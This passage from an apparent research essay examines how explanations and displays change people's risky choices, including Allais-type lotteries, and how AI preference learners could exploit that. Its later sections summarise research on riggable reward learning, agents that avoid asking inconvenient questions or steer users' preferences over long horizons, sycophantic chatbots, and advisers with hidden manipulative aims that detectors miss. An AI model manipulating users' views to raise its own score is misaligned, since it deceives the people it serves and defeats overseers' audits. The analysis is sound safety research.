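|---|---|---|---|---|
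| Better lottery | £12 | £14 | £96 | £96 |
| Worse lottery | £12 | £12 | £90 | £96 |

In the first experiment, about 70% of participants chose the worse lottery when the display grouped equal prizes together, as in the list. Only 18% chose it when the display split them up, as in the table. The display alone therefore made a difference of about 50 percentage points.

The training required people to switch between the two displays at least six times while comparing what each ticket would pay. They then chose again from the grouped display. Of 687 people, 166 moved from the worse lottery to the better one, but 92 moved in the opposite direction, so the share choosing the worse lottery fell by only 11 percentage points. The three researchers had disagreed before the experiment about how well training would work, but they had accepted that a fall to well below 50% on a similar new problem would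 be impressive.

Their second experiment, with 1,998 people, included a control group that waited 20 seconds instead of receiving training. The control group did not improve, and the training again reduced violations by about 11 points relative to it. Another group received the training before making any choice, so they had no earlier answer to defend. They did not do significantly better than the rest. The effect also remained after correcting for random errors. The training clearly taught some people something, but most did not apply it once the helpful display was gone. Participants had little incentive to concentrate, since only one would win a prize.

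Many of those who kept the worse lottery after this explanation seem to have been mistaken about the lotteries themselves. The researchers also asked one group of 395 which lottery was more likely to yield the better outcome. Both before and after training, about half the group chose the worse lottery and said it was the more likely one. Some may have misunderstood the question, since many also got it wrong in a simpler problem included as a check. Still, the number of wrong answers supports Gilboa's point that people may keep a choice because they haven't understood the explanation.

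Savage's table may have only a temporary effect on other people, just as most of the cycles that students removed in Benjamin and colleagues' study came back between sessions.

### How far people go to please an experimenter

In all these experiments, participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured how much this matters by telling one group that they expected higher answers on a task and another group that they expected lower ones. The answers people would give without this pressure should then lie between those of the two groups.

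De Quidt and colleagues ran seven experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks. According to a World Bank blog post, the tasks included choices about risk and uncertainty, and games that test honesty and trust. The bounds on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which is equivalent to about 6.5 percentage points for a choice between two options that splits people evenly. The researchers conclude that typical demand effects are "probably modest". A stronger version of the method, which asked people to do the experimenters a favour by giving higher or lower answers, shifted answers considerably more.

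By this measure, a wish to please would explain only a small part of the switching in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, where 53% of violators came to comply. But the comparison is limited, because those participants saw their own answers next to an argument against them, which puts more pressure on a person than a remark about what the researchers expect. They may also have deferred to the economists because they thought experts know more about gambles, rather than to please them. Someone with that belief might follow the advice just as readily in private. De Quidt and colleagues measured how people respond to an experimenter's wishes, not how they respond to expertise.

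A later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. Researchers commonly hide their hypothesis, for instance by showing each participant only one version of a task. An adviser who explains an axiom can't do this, because the explanation reveals which answers the axiom permits.

### Pressing people about an inconsistency

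Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein first found preference reversals in laboratory experiments published in 1971, and Slovic later observed them in a Las Vegas casino. In the laboratory, participants chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. After one experiment, an experimenter interviewed some of them, pointed out the conflict and pressed them to resolve it.

In a well-known transcript, the participant agrees that his answers are strange and reflect poorly on his reasoning, but says they don't trouble him. The experimenter then tries the money pump argument. Suppose the participant values the riskier bet at $5 and the safer one at $4, but would rather have the safer one. He should be willing to buy the riskier bet for $5, exchange it for the safer one, and sell that for $4. He would then have lost $1 and own neither bet, and the experimenter could start again.

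Some participants changed an answer as soon as they saw the conflict, others only after a long explanation, and a few never did. The money pump argument may have convinced those who changed late, or they may have wanted the conversation to end. Like the sure-thing principle, the argument does not determine which answer to change.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

Research on choice blindness suggests that asking people to explain their final answer doesn't settle whether they mean it. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In a few trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only about a quarter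 of these swaps. In the rest, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, sometimes citing features that only that face had.

False feedback about a choice can change later preferences. In a 2014 study by the same research group, people who chose again between the same faces became more likely to pick the one they had originally rejected. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that secretly altering people's answers to a political survey could shift their attitudes for up to a week. The shift was larger when people had given reasons for the altered answer, so explaining a position seems to move people toward it even if they didn't hold it before.

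Many of these choices were trivial, and people with firm preferences are probably harder to fool. But someone who has just revised a choice between unfamiliar gambles may not have a firm preference either. Suppose that 95% of people with a settled preference can give a fluent reason for their choice, and so can 80% of people who adopted theirs a minute ago. Hearing such a reason should raise the probability that the preference is settled from 50% to only about 54%. A fluent reason is weak evidence whenever both groups can produce one easily. According to query theory, the reasons people mention also depend partly on which question they considered first.

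Mongin's proposal to collect people's reasons could help advisers find mistakes. For example, someone who says they chose the worse lottery because it was more likely to pay well has revealed a false belief that an adviser can correct. Collecting reasons would be less reliable for confirming that the remaining violations express lasting preferences.

### Where reflection was malleable and where it was stubborn

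People's answers changed most when the procedure changed what they were looking at or thinking about as they chose, such as by splitting up the prizes, describing deaths instead of lives saved, or starting with a harsher example. An adviser can make these changes without saying anything false, and may do so without intending to influence anyone, since every explanation has to present the options in some way and start somewhere.

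People were more stubborn when the aim was to change their later responses or their views about a principle. Most could not apply the lesson of the ticket display to the ordinary one, and few changed their minds about whether wording should matter. This stubbornness is not a reliable sign of a considered preference, because it was common even among people who kept a lottery that was worse by any standard. If an adviser shows someone the ticket table and records their answer immediately, the person might not make the same choice the next day when shown Allais's original wording.

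## When the system that gives the arguments also learns from the answers

An adviser who controls the display, the order or the opening example has some control over the answer. A human adviser may have no use for this control, but an AI system that learns people's preferences uses the answer in its later work and may score better if people give one answer rather than the other.

### Two scripts

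Suppose an AI system advises many people who answered SR′, accept the sure-thing principle and want to repair the conflict, which they can do by moving to SS′ or to RR′. Assume for now that each has a settled view, the one they would reach after long and well-informed reflection, and that half would settle on SS′ and half on RR′. The system can explain the conflict with script A, which compares $500,000 for certain with a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million, or with script B, which compares two small chances. All the numbers in this example are illustrative:

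| | Report SS′ if settled on SS′ | Report SS′ if settled on RR′ | Report SS′ overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script A | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Script B | 40% | 10% | 25% |

The two scripts are equally accurate at measuring what people want. Under A, 90% of the SS′ people and 40% of the RR′ people report their settled view, and under B the figures are 40% and 90%. Overall, 65% of people report their settled view under each script.

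A learner that takes reports at face value will attribute SS′ with an average probability of 0.75 under A and 0.25 under B. Now suppose that the system judges its later work by the preferences it has recorded, and that tasks score 0.9 on average with SS′ users and 0.7 with RR′ users, perhaps because safe options rarely disappoint anyone. The expected scores are:

- **Script A:** 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85
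- **Script B:** 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.75

Any process that selects scripts by this score will select A. The process could be reinforcement learning, or a product team that tries each script for a month and keeps the one that scores higher. This can happen even if nobody intends to deceive anyone and every sentence in both scripts is true.

A more accurate script would also score lower than A. Suppose script C leads 90% of the people settled on SS′, and only 10% of those settled on RR′, to report SS′. It gets the right answer from 90% of people, but half of them report SS′, so it scores 0.80.

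### A learner that allows for its own influence

The system could instead treat a report as evidence that depends on the script. Under script A, an SS′ report is common whatever the person's settled view, so it should count for little. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who reports SS′ under A is settled on SS′ is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The same calculation for the other cases gives:

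| | Probability of SS′ after an SS′ report | Probability of SS′ after an RR′ report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Script B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 |

The average is 0.5 for any script, because the probabilities of "settled on SS′ and reports SS′" and "settled on SS′ and reports RR′" always add up to the probability of being settled on SS′. The expected score is then 0.80 whichever script the system uses, so steering people toward SS′ does not raise it.

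The system may still favor one script over another, but for a better reason. If each choice suits only one of the two kinds of people, the system will choose correctly for 65% of people after A or B and for 90% after C. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of learning leaves an incentive to gather information. They consider this mostly desirable, but note that it could also lead a system to interrogate its user by force.

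### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the difference between these two learners in general terms. An agent takes actions and receives observations, which together form a history *h*. A reward function *R* assigns a score to each complete history, and a learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function given a complete history. The agent's policy π determines how it acts, and so affects which histories are likely.

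A learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π, and if this also holds from every point partway through a history. Otherwise it is riggable. In the example, write R_SS and R_RR for the reward functions of the two kinds of people. The face-value learner's expectation is 0.75 R_SS + 0.25 R_RR under script A and 0.25 R_SS + 0.75 R_RR under script B, so its learning process is riggable.

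An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Let μ stand for an environment, meaning a full description of how the world responds to the agent. The process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities P(R | μ), fixed independently of what the agent does, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

In words, the condition is that the right reward function is a fact about the world, which the agent's actions can help it discover but not change. The learner that accounts for its own influence meets this condition, because each person's settled view is part of the environment and the learner uses reports only to estimate that view.

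Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and it earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins instead. Swapping keeps the chance of being rewarded for a White win at 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

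In a counterpart to the advice example, a hypothetical script provokes people into contradicting themselves. Under this script, 10% of those settled on SS′ report SS′, as do 90% of those settled on RR′. Half of the people report SS′, as under script C, but nine in ten reports are now wrong. An auditor who checked only whether the choice of script changed the average would miss these errors.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. This is only limited reassurance, because the counterpart may include reward functions that nobody wants. In one of their examples, it has to include a reward function that nobody in the example wants, "one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's".

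### Giving up reward to get a convenient answer

An agent that maximises the value of a learning process chooses the policy with the highest

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h).

The agent's actions appear in this formula twice, because they affect what happens and, under a riggable process, also affect which reward function is used to evaluate it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward is worth 10 and the doctor's is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask determines the career. Suppose that asking the mother also loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father, even though asking him would be better under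 either reward function.

The same can happen with the two scripts. Suppose script A is tiresome and lowers the score by 0.05 for everyone:

| | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with SS′ users | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Score with RR′ users | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Face-value learner's expected score | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Script A is now worse for both kinds of users, but the face-value learner still prefers it, and would do so for any penalty below 0.10. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an optimal agent never does this if its learning process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, the optimal agent may not do it under the current rewards, but some change to the rewards attached to the process's possible conclusions would make it do so.

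### Learning from what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, using the example of an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward function that somebody will put in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write one itself. If it must instead maximise the one that somebody would have put there had nobody switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. In general, the designer picks a fixed default policy, and the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned by following that policy, regardless of what it actually does.

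They tested this in a small grid world based on the career example. An ordinary agent accepted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, while a counterfactual agent pursued the reward function that the mother would have named. If the career was banker, reaching the money gave a reward of 10. If it was doctor, reaching the stethoscope gave a reward of 1. Each step subtracted 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent assigned each career a probability of one half.

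| Situation | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor, and the agent knows this | Walk to the mother for an answer it already knows, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor, and the agent knows this | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
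| The parents' answers are independent and unknown | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most troubling for a system that gives advice. An agent that expects an inconvenient answer does better if it never asks. A preference learner with the same incentive might explain the conflict in the Allais pattern only to people it expected to choose SS′, and not mention it to people it predicted would switch to RR′.

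In the advice example, a learner using the counterfactual method would predict what each person would have reported after some default script, and its accuracy would depend on which script was the default. With C as the default, the learner would be right for 90% of people. With A, it would assign SS′ an average probability of 0.75 whatever it did, so it would be uninfluenceable but still wrong for 35% of people.

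The method also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance. This conflicts with how designers usually want to work, which is to correct a system after seeing how it behaves.

### Where the influence model gets its numbers

The Bayesian learner must be given the rates at which script A draws SS′, which are 90% in one group and 60% in the other. Everitt and colleagues identify this requirement as the main difficulty with learning people's real preferences directly. Because nobody observes those preferences, the system cannot learn from its data how reports depend on them, so a designer has to specify the relationship. The counterfactual method avoids this problem because a system can learn what people report after a default script, but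 the method then treats those reports as the standard.

Even with an unlimited number of users assigned to scripts at random, the system would observe only that 75% report SS′ after A and 25% after B. This is enough to establish that the scripts matter, but several incompatible accounts fit the same figures:

| Account | People settled on SS′ | Script A draws SS′ from | Script B draws SS′ from | Share of SS′ reports under A that are correct |
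|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scripts mislead | 50% | 90% of SS′ people, 60% of RR′ people | 40% of SS′ people, 10% of RR′ people | 60% |
| Only B misleads | 75% | Every SS′ person, no RR′ people | A third of SS′ people, no RR′ people | 100% |
| Only A misleads | 25% | Every SS′ person, two thirds of RR′ people | Every SS′ person, no RR′ people | 33% |

If the middle account is true, script A corrects people's errors and script B leads them to abandon a sound conclusion. If the last account is true, the reverse holds.

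A mistaken influence model also brings back the incentive to steer. Suppose the system estimates that A draws SS′ from 40% of RR′ people, when the true figure is 60%. It will then underestimate how many SS′ reports the script produced. Its average probability of SS′ under A rises to about 0.555, and its expected score rises to 0.811, compared with 0.80 under B. The advantage is small, but an optimiser that compares scripts over many users will find it. If the system detects that 75% of people report SS′ under A when it expected 65%, it could correct its figure for the script's influence, or it could raise its estimate of how many people are settled on SS′.

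### Mistakes and preferences in the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem extends to all behaviour. They represent a person by a reward function *R*, for what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. The person's policy, *p*(*R*), specifies what they would do in every situation. An observer who knows the whole policy still cannot work out *p* and *R* separately, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

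Take someone who answers SR′ and moves to SS′ after hearing script A. At least four descriptions fit:

- The person wanted S′ all along, made a slip in the second problem, and corrected it.
- The person wants R′ but gives way when somebody argues with them.
- The person wants exactly what they choose at each moment, so they made no mistake before or after the script.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they choose, and has a planner that always picks the worst option.

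All four predict the same answers to every question under every script. Asking the person which is right doesn't solve this, because the reply is also behaviour, and to interpret it the observer has to assume something about when people describe themselves accurately.

When theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. They show that absurd descriptions are among the simplest, including ones in which people want whatever they do. Reversing both the planner and the reward function, as in the last description on the list, adds almost nothing to the length. They argue qualitatively, without a proof, that a realistic account will be longer because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates.

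Observers therefore have to make what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. "Violations of the sure-thing principle are mistakes" is one such assumption, and "violations are preferences" is another. A record of choices alone can't establish either. There is also reason not to rely simply on people's own verdicts about their mistakes, because one argument was sometimes enough to change the verdict in Slovic and Tversky's experiment.

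Some assumptions are still better than others. A system will seldom be wrong to treat a misread probability as a mistake. The theorem matters most where informed people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as Savage and Allais did.

A system that models people as irrational may also have an incentive to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can replace a person's behaviour with behaviour that fits a new reward function. The agent assigns only a small probability ε to the new reward function being what the person really wants. Suppose serving an RR′ person as they are scores 0.70, while replacing their behaviour scores 0.90 by the new preference and 0.69 by the old one. With ε = 0.1, the expected score of replacement is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.711, which is higher than 0.70, so the agent would replace the behaviour. The incentive is strongest when replacement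 barely lowers the score under the old preference, as it would for someone whose utility for $500,000 is close to the 10/11 threshold.

### Changing people's answers to fit the learner

When people don't answer the way a learning algorithm assumes they will, designers can also change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* to make human feedback easier for reward-learning algorithms to interpret. Participants learned how many points each event in a simple game was worth, then compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle. One type of algorithm assumes that people prefer the route that collects more points, while another assumes that they prefer the route with better decisions, measured by how far each move falls short of the best available.

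The researchers tried three ways of bringing answers into line with one assumption or the other:

- **Displaying the relevant number for each route.** This moved answers toward the assumption in both cases, in an experiment with 124 people.
- **Training people to calculate it.** This also worked in both cases, with ten people in each group. When people then switched to a different game, only the training about points still had a significant effect on their answers.
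- **Changing the question.** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly toward counting points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the original game. Each group had only nine people.

Explaining the sure-thing principle to someone before an expected-utility learner learns from their answers resembles the training in these experiments. It makes the answers fit the learner's model, which can look like evidence that the learner has correctly learned what the person wants. But in one experiment, training people to count points made their answers fit the model better and the algorithm's results worse. The reward function it learned from their answers led to worse behaviour than the one it learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards from such answers.

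Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change only how people express their preferences, and they could check the results because they had taught everyone the true point values beforehand. An adviser helping someone with Allais's problems has no similar standard for checking the revised answers, because nobody has taught that person how much $500,000 is worth to them.

### When the script changes the preference

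So far, the scripts have changed what people report but not their settled views. Suppose instead that reports are always honest, but script A converts half of the RR′ people to SS′ and script B converts half of the SS′ people to RR′. Again, 75% report SS′ after A and 25% after B. The face-value learner is now right about everyone, and it still earns 0.85 with A and 0.75 with B. Recording people's current preferences accurately does not remove the incentive to change them if the system can.

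Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a model for this case, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. A standard Markov decision process describes an agent whose actions move the world from one state to another, with a fixed reward function scoring each step. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge outcomes. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The agent's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ, according to probabilities

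T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

The same person can then score the same step differently at different times. If no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to decide whose judgement counts.

One option is to score each step by the preferences the person has at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He would score this at −100 at first, but the theories change his preferences so that he scores it at +100. Over three or more steps, the system gets a higher total score by converting him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time are already optimising something close to real-time reward.

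Another option is to keep using the preferences the person had at the start. An RR′ person's original preferences would then count against a conversion to SS′, but they would count in the same way against a genuine correction. If someone chose R′ because they misread a probability, the system's goal would include that mistake, and pointing it out would not advance the goal. This objective also doesn't prevent all influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. A system that pursues his original ambition turns him into a poet who wishes he weren't one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use.

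By their definition, a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of how θ develops, compared with a system that does nothing. Any explanation that leads someone to revise an Allais pattern therefore counts as influence, whether it corrects a misreading or exploits a weakness. We can use the definition to tell whether a system has had an effect, but not whether the effect is acceptable.

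### How far ahead the system plans

The strength of the incentive depends on the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count when the system chooses an action. Suppose converting an RR′ person takes a long, irritating conversation that lowers the score once by 0.5, after which each task scores 0.9 instead of 0.7. In a variant, the person loses trust in the system after the fifth task, and later tasks score 0.4.

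| Tasks in the horizon | Leave the person alone | Convert, no loss of trust | Convert, trust lost after five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

With no loss of trust, conversion yields a net gain in reward from the third task on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average real-time reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change. A larger loss of reward from causing the change only lengthens the horizon required. If the conversation reduced reward by 100 instead of 0.5, the system would need a horizon of just over 500 tasks.

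When people lose trust, conversion raises the system's score only for horizons of three to six tasks. A longer horizon lets the system account for the damage, if the damage affects its score. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts attention at once but disappoints people later. A longer horizon will not help if people never notice that a system has steered them, or don't mind once it has.

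The horizon also limits what a system can learn to do. A system trained on two-message conversations cannot learn a method of persuasion that takes ten messages. But even with a horizon of a single step, a system still has an incentive to use influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait. For example, an adviser that users rate at the end of each conversation could learn to favour script A if people who have just chosen the safe option give higher ratings.

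*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 position paper, acknowledges that a system with detailed information about a user can also predict which arguments will work on them, and that over a long relationship the system's own objectives could become part of what the user wants. The paper calls this preference laundering. In the two-script example, such a system could choose the script most likely to bring each person to SS′.

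### When there is no settled view to recover

The learner that allows for its influence infers a person's view from their report, which works only if the person has a view. Someone whose utility for $500,000 is a range that includes 10/11 may not have one. Suppose a quarter of people are settled on SS′, a quarter on RR′, and the other half have no settled view and accept whatever conclusion the script favours. If settled people always report honestly, 75% of people report SS′ after script A and 25% after script B, as before.

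If a learner includes only the two settled types in its model and uses the original 90% and 60%, it will assign anyone who reports SS′ under A a 60% chance of being settled on SS′ and a 40% chance of being settled on RR′. In fact, a third of the people who give this report are settled on SS′, none are settled on RR′, and two thirds had no view until the system gave them one. The learner's average stays at 0.5 under both scripts, so it passes the test for unriggable learning, but for half of the population it is estimating a settled view that doesn't exist.

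Adding a third type, "not settled", would help with part of this. The system could then learn from resistance, since in this example anyone who reports RR′ after script A must already have held that view, and it could treat agreement with a script as weak evidence of a preference. But the designer would still have to specify how common unsettled people are, and couldn't infer this from the figures of 75% and 25%, which are equally consistent with nobody being unsettled.

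*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much can depend on this assumption. It formalises the problem of inferring what people want while they are still finding out, as when someone discovers their tastes by watching films. In its model, a fixed but unknown reward function determines what the person will enjoy. This is often plausible for films, because watching one gives the person evidence about their tastes. A hypothetical choice between SS′ and RR′ gives no such evidence, and the person making it may be forming an attitude to risk rather than discovering one.

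Kanwal and Tran review psychological research in which making a choice changes what people later prefer, mostly when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. If that holds for risky choices too, a script will have the most lasting effect on people who had no settled view. Some of the students in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment said the questions had changed what they wanted. For people like this, the system's choice of script partly determines what they prefer, so it cannot choose the script by estimating their earlier view.

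## What is known about AI systems' influence on choices

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole process, in which an AI system argues for an axiom, people revise their risky choices, and the system learns from the revisions. None seems to have tested even the first two steps, with an AI model in place of Humphrey and Kruse's economists. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people talked to an AI adviser about one choice at a time, from tests of language models' own attitudes to risk, and from a few systems that prompt people to reflect and then learn from their answers.

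### Conversations about one choice at a time

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, came closest to a direct test. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them. Each of 1,510 US adults made ten decisions from a set of 30. In one, they stated the lowest guaranteed payment they would accept instead of a 50% chance of winning $3. In another, they stated the chance of winning $3 that they valued as much as a guaranteed $0.30.

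Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided at once, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after the same time with a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions:

| | No conversation | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to build confidence |
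|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the person's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' final choices, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured what people were already inclined to do, yet it narrowed the gap by about a fifth. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot raised considerations people had neglected, and that this outweighed the effect of its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

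Both chatbots ran on the same two language models, but the extra instruction, which people could not see, removed most of the narrowing. The confidence-building chatbot left people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, but it seems to have improved their accuracy less. People's confidence after talking to an AI adviser is therefore poor evidence that the adviser helped them.

Whether the narrowing helps a preference learner depends on why people leaned different ways before the conversation. If they want different things, their later answers understate the difference, but if some had misunderstood the task, the later answers are more accurate. The narrowing was larger where people had failed a comprehension question (0.36 standard deviations, against 0.19 elsewhere), which suggests that the conversation corrected some misunderstandings, but a difference of that size could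 be chance (p = 0.14).

The experiment does not closely resemble the Allais problems. Nobody argued for a rule of consistency, and only about one participant in ten would have received both of the lottery questions described above. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test whether anyone's answers were consistent with one another. They did find that the effect was about the same in tasks with and without risk, so there is no sign that risky choices are unusually resistant to this kind of advice.

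### Admired advice and hidden aims

People can think highly of an AI adviser without doing anything differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. About 420 of the 572 participants made a decision, and the rest were advisers.

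Participants rated the AI advisers as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, by about 0.9 to 1 standard deviation on each measure. But the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences in donations was statistically significant.

The paper's full title states that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The published figures imply a 95% interval for the effect of AI advice, compared with no advice, of about £10 less to £1 more. A £10 fall would be a third of the average donation. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions, as they did in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment. There were probably few such changes here, because the amounts people named before the conversation predicted their final donations very well.

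Experiments on political persuasion have found clearer effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with almost 77,000 British adults about political issues. The models changed people's attitudes, and training them to persuade increased the effect by up to half. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

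These results are compatible with Maier and colleagues'. Hackenburg's models were set up to change people's minds, whereas the donation adviser was instructed only to give advice and stay on topic. It affirmed what people were planning to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The political experiments also measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. An adviser explaining the sure-thing principle would fall between these two cases, because it would argue against the person's current answers but have no obvious reason to favor one way of revising them.

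An AI system might acquire such a reason from whoever deploys it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Before and after the conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement. For the investing question, the statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

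The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the conversations. The scores did not track how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models' direct predictions of the change did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but this leaves at least three quarters of the variation unexplained. An auditor who searched an adviser's conversations for manipulative tactics would therefore learn little about how much the adviser had changed people's views.

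Shen and colleagues measured beliefs, but they describe a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues that measured choices. In that experiment, advisers with hidden manipulative aims moved people toward harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Advisers given only a hidden aim were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological tactics.

### AI models as aids against bias

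The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, tested whether AI advice makes people's decisions more consistent in an online trial with 3,793 adults in the UK and US (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group had no AI support, a second could choose to consult Google's Gemini, and a third had to consult it before answering. For a fourth group, Gemini was instructed to encourage reflection and not to give answers.

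Each scenario had two versions that differed in something that should not matter. In the sunk-cost scenario, for example, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better room was available free. Some had already paid $300 that they could not get back and others only $30. The table compares the group without AI and the group that had to consult it:

| Bias | What the trial measured | No AI | AI advice required |
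|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | How many more people kept the hotel room after paying the larger sum | 29 percentage points | 16 percentage points |
| Outcome bias | How many more people switched to a worse route after bad luck on the better one | 32 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Anchoring | How far a random number shifted the median estimate of daily US births | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Decoy effect | How far an inferior third option drew people to the option it resembled | No increase | Larger than without AI |

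Many people dropped out because the AI was slow to respond. In the group that had to consult it, 70% finished, compared with 94% of the group without it. This difference in dropout is a serious flaw, but it probably doesn't explain the main results. For dropout alone to explain the difference between the groups, the additional people who left would need a gap of about 96 percentage points on outcome bias and 67 on sunk costs, compared with 10 and 16 among those who stayed.

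The decoy result better shows what could go wrong with an adviser on the Allais problems. People chose between magazine subscriptions, and some saw an extra option that cost as much as the best one but offered less. Gemini could correctly identify the extra option as a decoy that pushes people toward the expensive subscription, and then recommend that subscription as the most logical choice. When the decoy was absent, Gemini could warn people against the same subscription. Each piece of advice sounded like help with a bias, but together they made people's choices less consistent.

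The other three biases also differ from the Allais pattern. The free room is better whatever the person has already paid, and the number of births has a correct value, so an adviser can simply give the answer. This may be why the reflective version of Gemini did not significantly reduce the sunk-cost effect. People also did not seem to learn a general lesson, since those who had used AI did no better than the rest when they later faced new sunk-cost and decoy problems without it. Similarly, most people in Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues' study could not manage without the ticket display.

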